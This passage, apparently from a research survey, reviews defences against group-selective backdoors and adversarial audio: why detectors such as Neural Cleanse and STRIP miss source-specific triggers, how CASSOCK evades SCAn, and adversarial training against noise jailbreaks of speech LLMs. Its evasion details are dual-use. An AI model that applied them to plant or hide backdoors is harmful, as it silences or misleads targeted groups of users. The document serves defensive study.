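The operator can intrude less on users' privacy by examining only the blank requests and a random sample of the others. In the example, women make up 10% of requests but 41% of blanks. After 10,000 requests, the operator could compare the roughly 45 blanks with 200 other recordings instead of classifying every user. It would first have to exclude recordings that contain no speech. If ordinary blanks made up 2% of traffic, women's share of all blanks would be only about 16%.

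The operator could also send recordings from volunteers of known gender and language through the same microphones and software as real requests. This would reveal a segment that the attacker adds to everything on that route, but not one that reaches only some users. With either method, the operator has to guess which attribute matters, because statistics by gender would not reveal an attack on one accent.

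### Why backdoor detectors miss source-specific triggers

Most backdoor detectors rely on the trigger working on any input. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign every image to a given class. If one class needs an unusually small pattern, that pattern may be the attacker's trigger. A source-specific trigger works only on images from certain classes, so this search can't be relied on to find it.

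Tang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on 1,376 traffic-sign models with source-specific backdoors. It flagged 6.5% of the classes that the attacker had chosen as sink classes and 5.4% of the other classes, so a flag was almost no evidence that a class was a sink class.

They also compared several detectors, each set to catch 95% of attacks. The table shows how often each one raised a false alarm. Random guessing would give a false alarm rate of 95%.

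| Detector | Sign of a backdoor | False alarms, ordinary backdoor | False alarms, source-specific backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | One small pattern moves every image into a class | 9.4% | 95.3% |
| Activation Clustering | A class's internal vectors form two clusters | 0% | 77.5% |
| SentiNet | Part of one image changes the labels of others | 0.08% | 82.6% |
| STRIP | The label survives when other images are laid on top | 1.8% | 75.4% |
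| SCAn | A class fits two groups better than one | 0% | 0.15% |

STRIP fails because the image it overlays on an input obscures the source class. A trigger that works only on right-turn signs stops working once the sign no longer looks like a right-turn sign. Tang and colleagues gave STRIP an advantage by overlaying only images from the source class, but the false-alarm rate was still 54.2%.

Methods for repairing a model did little better. In tests on CIFAR-10, one lowered the success rate of a source-specific backdoor from 76% to 74%, and another from 98% to 92%.

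Neural Cleanse also has a problem with two-class models, such as the toxic-comment classifier in *BadFair*. It measures how far the size of the smallest pattern is from the median size and divides this by the typical distance from the median. With two patterns, both distances are half the difference between the sizes, so the ratio is always 1. A fixed scaling factor reduces this to 0.67, below the alarm threshold of 2. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the method can never flag a two-class model. The paper also found that, even with an ordinary backdoor, the method gave correct results for only one of eight combinations of large network and dataset, so a clean result is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

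### SCAn and the attacks that weakened it

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer) to detect source-specific backdoors. It treats each internal vector as the sum of an identity, shared by everything in a class, and a variation. In face recognition, the identity is the person and the variation covers pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that variation has the same spread in every class, and estimates this spread from a small set of clean images.

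If an attacker has labelled photos of an administrator as the CEO, the CEO's class contains two identities. For the vectors R_t in class t, SCAn computes

$$J_t=2\log\frac{P(R_t\mid\text{two identities})}{P(R_t\mid\text{one identity})}$$

and flags classes where J is far above the median. Activation Clustering also looks for two groups, but it examines each class alone and can mistake a difference in lighting for a second identity. SCAn has learned from the other classes which differences are normal.

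In one test, SCAn worked with a clean set of only 0.3% of the dataset, and in another it still worked when the attacker had contaminated 17% of the supposedly clean images. But SCAn also needs access to the model's internal vectors and a supply of attack images to examine, so it suits someone checking training data collected from outside. A hospital that downloads a finished model has no attack images until the attack begins. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 attack images before it can reliably recognise more, and most of those 50 would already have had their intended effect.

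Tang and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector. They adjusted a trigger through 10,000 rounds of training and testing, which took a month, but J did not fall meaningfully. Wang and colleagues later evaded the detector in *CASSOCK* by building the trigger from features of the sink class. To have pictures classified as horses, for example, the attacker uses the parts of horse pictures that most influence the model. The model then processes the poisoned images like real members of the class, so no second identity stands out.

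The table shows how often three defences worked, first on CIFAR-10 and then on traffic signs. This version of Neural Cleanse searches for a separate pattern for each ordered pair of classes, so 43 kinds of sign require 1,806 searches instead of 43. Februus removes the most influential part of an image and fills the gap from its surroundings.

| Defence | Standard source-specific attack | Fainter trigger in poisoned images | Trigger made from the sink class | Both changes |
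|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 64%, 61% | 35%, 31% | 3%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Extended Neural Cleanse | 41%, 46% | 22%, 25% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Februus | 61%, 57% | 27%, 25% | 11%, 13% | 6%, 4% |

SCAn was nearly perfect against the standard attack in the original tests but clearly did much worse here. The rates aren't directly comparable because the two teams used different settings. The fall to zero within *CASSOCK* is a fairer comparison because all four columns come from one team's experiments.

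### Audio backdoors

Defences for speech models are less developed. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) calls research on backdoors in hearing systems "nascent" and describes one attack on speech recognisers that has no dedicated defence.

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) detects triggered recordings using only the model's final answers. It alters each recording in two ways and checks whether the answer changes. Mild distortion leaves speech recognisable but can break a delicate trigger, so an answer that changes under it is suspicious. Laying other audio on top obscures the speech but may leave a strong trigger working, so an answer that stays the same is also suspicious. At the threshold where STEP flags clean recordings at the same rate as it misses triggered ones, its error rate averaged 4.5% over seven attacks.

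STEP's false positive rate is low for a laboratory test but high for a service where triggers are rare. If 20 of 1,000 recordings carry a trigger, STEP would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 44 others.

STEP's definition of a backdoor also assumes that the trigger works whenever it is present. If the trigger worked only on women's voices, the overlaid audio might hide the speaker's gender and stop the backdoor from acting, as happens with STRIP. The distortion test could still work, since it relies on the trigger being fragile rather than dominant. A backdoor activated by one person's natural voice might escape both tests, because it has no added signal to disrupt and moderate noise did little to stop that attack.

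### Training a model to resist perturbations

Adversarial training trains a model on attacked inputs paired with the correct answers. For universal perturbations, the standard method keeps one shared perturbation, and each step updates it to cause more errors while updating the model's weights to cause fewer. Class-wise training uses a separate perturbation for each class, which exposes the model to a wider range of patterns.

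The table shows accuracy without and with a universal perturbation.

| Dataset and network | No defence | Shared perturbation | One per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9% → 20.9% | 93.7% → 88.5% | 93.6% → 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 96.2% → 20.2% | 94.4% → 89.8% | 94.9% → 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.5% → 6.6% | 69.7% → 66.8% | 70.3% → 68.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, Wide-ResNet | 97.6% → 49.6% | 89.0% → 81.3% | 91.0% → 90.4% |

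Class-wise training improved accuracy under attack by between 1 and 9 points over the shared method. The 5-point gain for the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 partly reflects a weak baseline, since the shared method scored 89.8% in this comparison but 91.8% in its developers' own tests. Both kinds of training reduced accuracy on clean pictures, by about one point on CIFAR-10 and more than six on CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet classes. Class-wise training helped the most vulnerable classes, such as birds and cats, more than the rest.

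There is some reason to expect protection against selective attacks too. A selective attack on cats must fool the model on cats and also leave other inputs unaffected, so under the same noise limit, the best one can't succeed on cats more often than the best unselective attack. A model that resisted every class-wise perturbation would therefore resist the selective ones as well.

But the published accuracy figures come from perturbations aimed at all classes together. Benz and colleagues don't report how the trained models perform against the strongest perturbation for each class or against their own earlier selective attacks. They also limited pixel changes to 8, while *CD-UAP* allowed 15 on ImageNet.

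In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Interspeech 2025), Alexos, Peri and colleagues used adversarial training to defend speech LLMs against attacks that add faint noise to a spoken harmful request to make the model comply. They trained two models to refuse such recordings, using four hours of harmful questions, and alternated this with training on harmless questions to keep the models useful.

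Under the strongest attack, the larger model responded safely 71.2% of the time, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety training. For the smaller model, the rate rose from 7.6% to at most 33.3%. The test had only 66 questions, so each percentage has a standard error of up to about six points. The automated judge caught only 65% of the responses that people considered unsafe, so the true safety rates are probably lower.

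These attacks used new noise for each recording, which is normally harder to resist than one fixed sound of the same kind. But the noise was barely perceptible and was added over the speech, whereas a muting segment can be loud and comes before the speech, so training against one may not help against the other. Ma and colleagues call for more robust training in response to their attacks, but nobody appears to have trained a speech LLM on selective segments.

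Altering a model's activations while it runs can defend it without retraining. MBZUAI's *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* describes such a defence for Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. The defence is again for perturbations that make a model answer harmful requests regardless of who is speaking.

### Cleaning the audio

A service can also process recordings before the model receives them to try to destroy the attacker's signal. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on a sound that makes Qwen2-Audio respond as if someone had said "Hey Qwen". The tests used both the original file and an iPhone recording of it playing through a laptop.

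| Processing | Success rate: original file | Success rate: recorded through the air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec compression, 1.5 to 12 kbps | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec compression, 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |

EnCodec, a neural codec that compresses audio by replacing short stretches with the nearest entries in learned codebooks, worked best. But each percentage in the table comes from ten runs with the same sound, so it is weak evidence about other sounds. Sadasivan and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knew about the processing could design sounds to survive it. Their own sounds survive shifts in time only because they included such shifts in the search.

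Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested codecs against attackers who plan for them. When the attacker did not know the codec, a faint attack raised the word error rate of Whisper-base from about 5% to 38.5%. MP3 and Opus compression reduced this to about 19%, and three neural codecs reduced it to between 9% and 11%. For another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, MP3 did more harm than the attack, raising the error rate under attack from 10.1% to 17.5%.

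Codecs are hard to attack through gradients because a tiny change in the sound usually leaves the choice of nearest codebook entry unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. A common workaround is to compute gradients as if the codec did nothing, but Prescott and colleagues found that this can make the defence look stronger than it is. When they used a smooth blend of nearby entries to search for attacks, then tested those attacks on the real codec, the compression settings that had looked best lost most of their advantage. A codec's success against an attacker who doesn't know about it is therefore weak evidence that it would stop one who does.

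Processing also degrades speech when there is no attack. In *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), cleaning methods designed without knowledge of the perturbation weakened its effect but raised the word error rate and did not recover the original speech. If processing harms some accents more than others, a defence against a selective attack could itself create a disparity between accents, though a smaller one than the attack would.

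### Finding the segment or checking the result

Cutting the first 3.2 seconds of every recording would remove the selective segments that Ma and colleagues place before the speech, but also the first words of anyone who starts speaking immediately. Software could instead remove only the parts that don't sound like speech. An attacker might respond by disguising the segment or placing it elsewhere. Trimming also does nothing against noise that covers the whole recording.

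A detector can instead look for signs of tampering. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained one only on genuine recordings, so that it would not depend on known attacks. They tested it on attacks against systems that verify a speaker's identity, using a collection of 628,000 samples that includes sounds played through loudspeakers. Its error rate, measured the same way as STEP's, was 11.2%. In the example with 20 attacked requests in 1,000, it would catch about 18 and wrongly flag about 110.

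Such a detector has an advantage against selective attacks because the segment is present even when it has no effect. Men's recordings therefore provide as much evidence of the mute-women attack as women's do. The detector has 20 requests with the segment to find, rather than 4.5 blanks, and the operator doesn't need to know anyone's gender.

A defence that checks the output does not need to recognise the muting segment. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists one method that compares the transcript of a whole recording with transcripts of its parts, and another that compares transcripts from several models. Both seem well suited to detecting muting. If the whole recording gives a blank transcript but its second half gives text, something at the start probably stopped the model. If a second recogniser returns text where the first returned nothing, the recording evidently contains speech. Muting segments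 have transferred poorly between models, so one segment would rarely silence both.

The service would need these checks only when a transcript is blank, so they would add little computing. The checks would miss attacks that change a few words instead of silencing the speaker, unless the service ran both models on every input. An attacker with access to both models could also try to compute one segment that mutes both.

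### Untested combinations

All the defences tested on selective attacks target backdoors. Researchers have tested detectors on source-specific image triggers, fine-pruning and spectral signatures on the persistent fairness backdoor, and clean fine-tuning and voice anonymisation on the speaker-activated backdoor. The tests of class-wise training, adversarial training of speech LLMs and audio processing used attacks meant to work on everyone. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a defence tested on the gender or language segments.

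Such a test would have to give results for each group, because a defence can look effective while failing to protect the group under attack. In the service with 1,000 requests, suppose a codec weakens the mute-women segment just enough that it no longer affects men but still silences the same women. The number of blank transcripts would fall from 4.5 to 1.8, so the codec would appear to stop 59% of the attack if the test counted only the total. The codec could also make the attack harder to discover, because the men whose complaints might have exposed it would no longer get blank transcripts.

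This is a realistic possibility because making the language segments quieter removed most of their side effects on English speakers, and clean fine-tuning made the persistent medical backdoor more selective as it grew weaker. A convincing test would compute new segments with the defence in place, try several values of α, and compare the success and false-positive rates with those of the undefended model.
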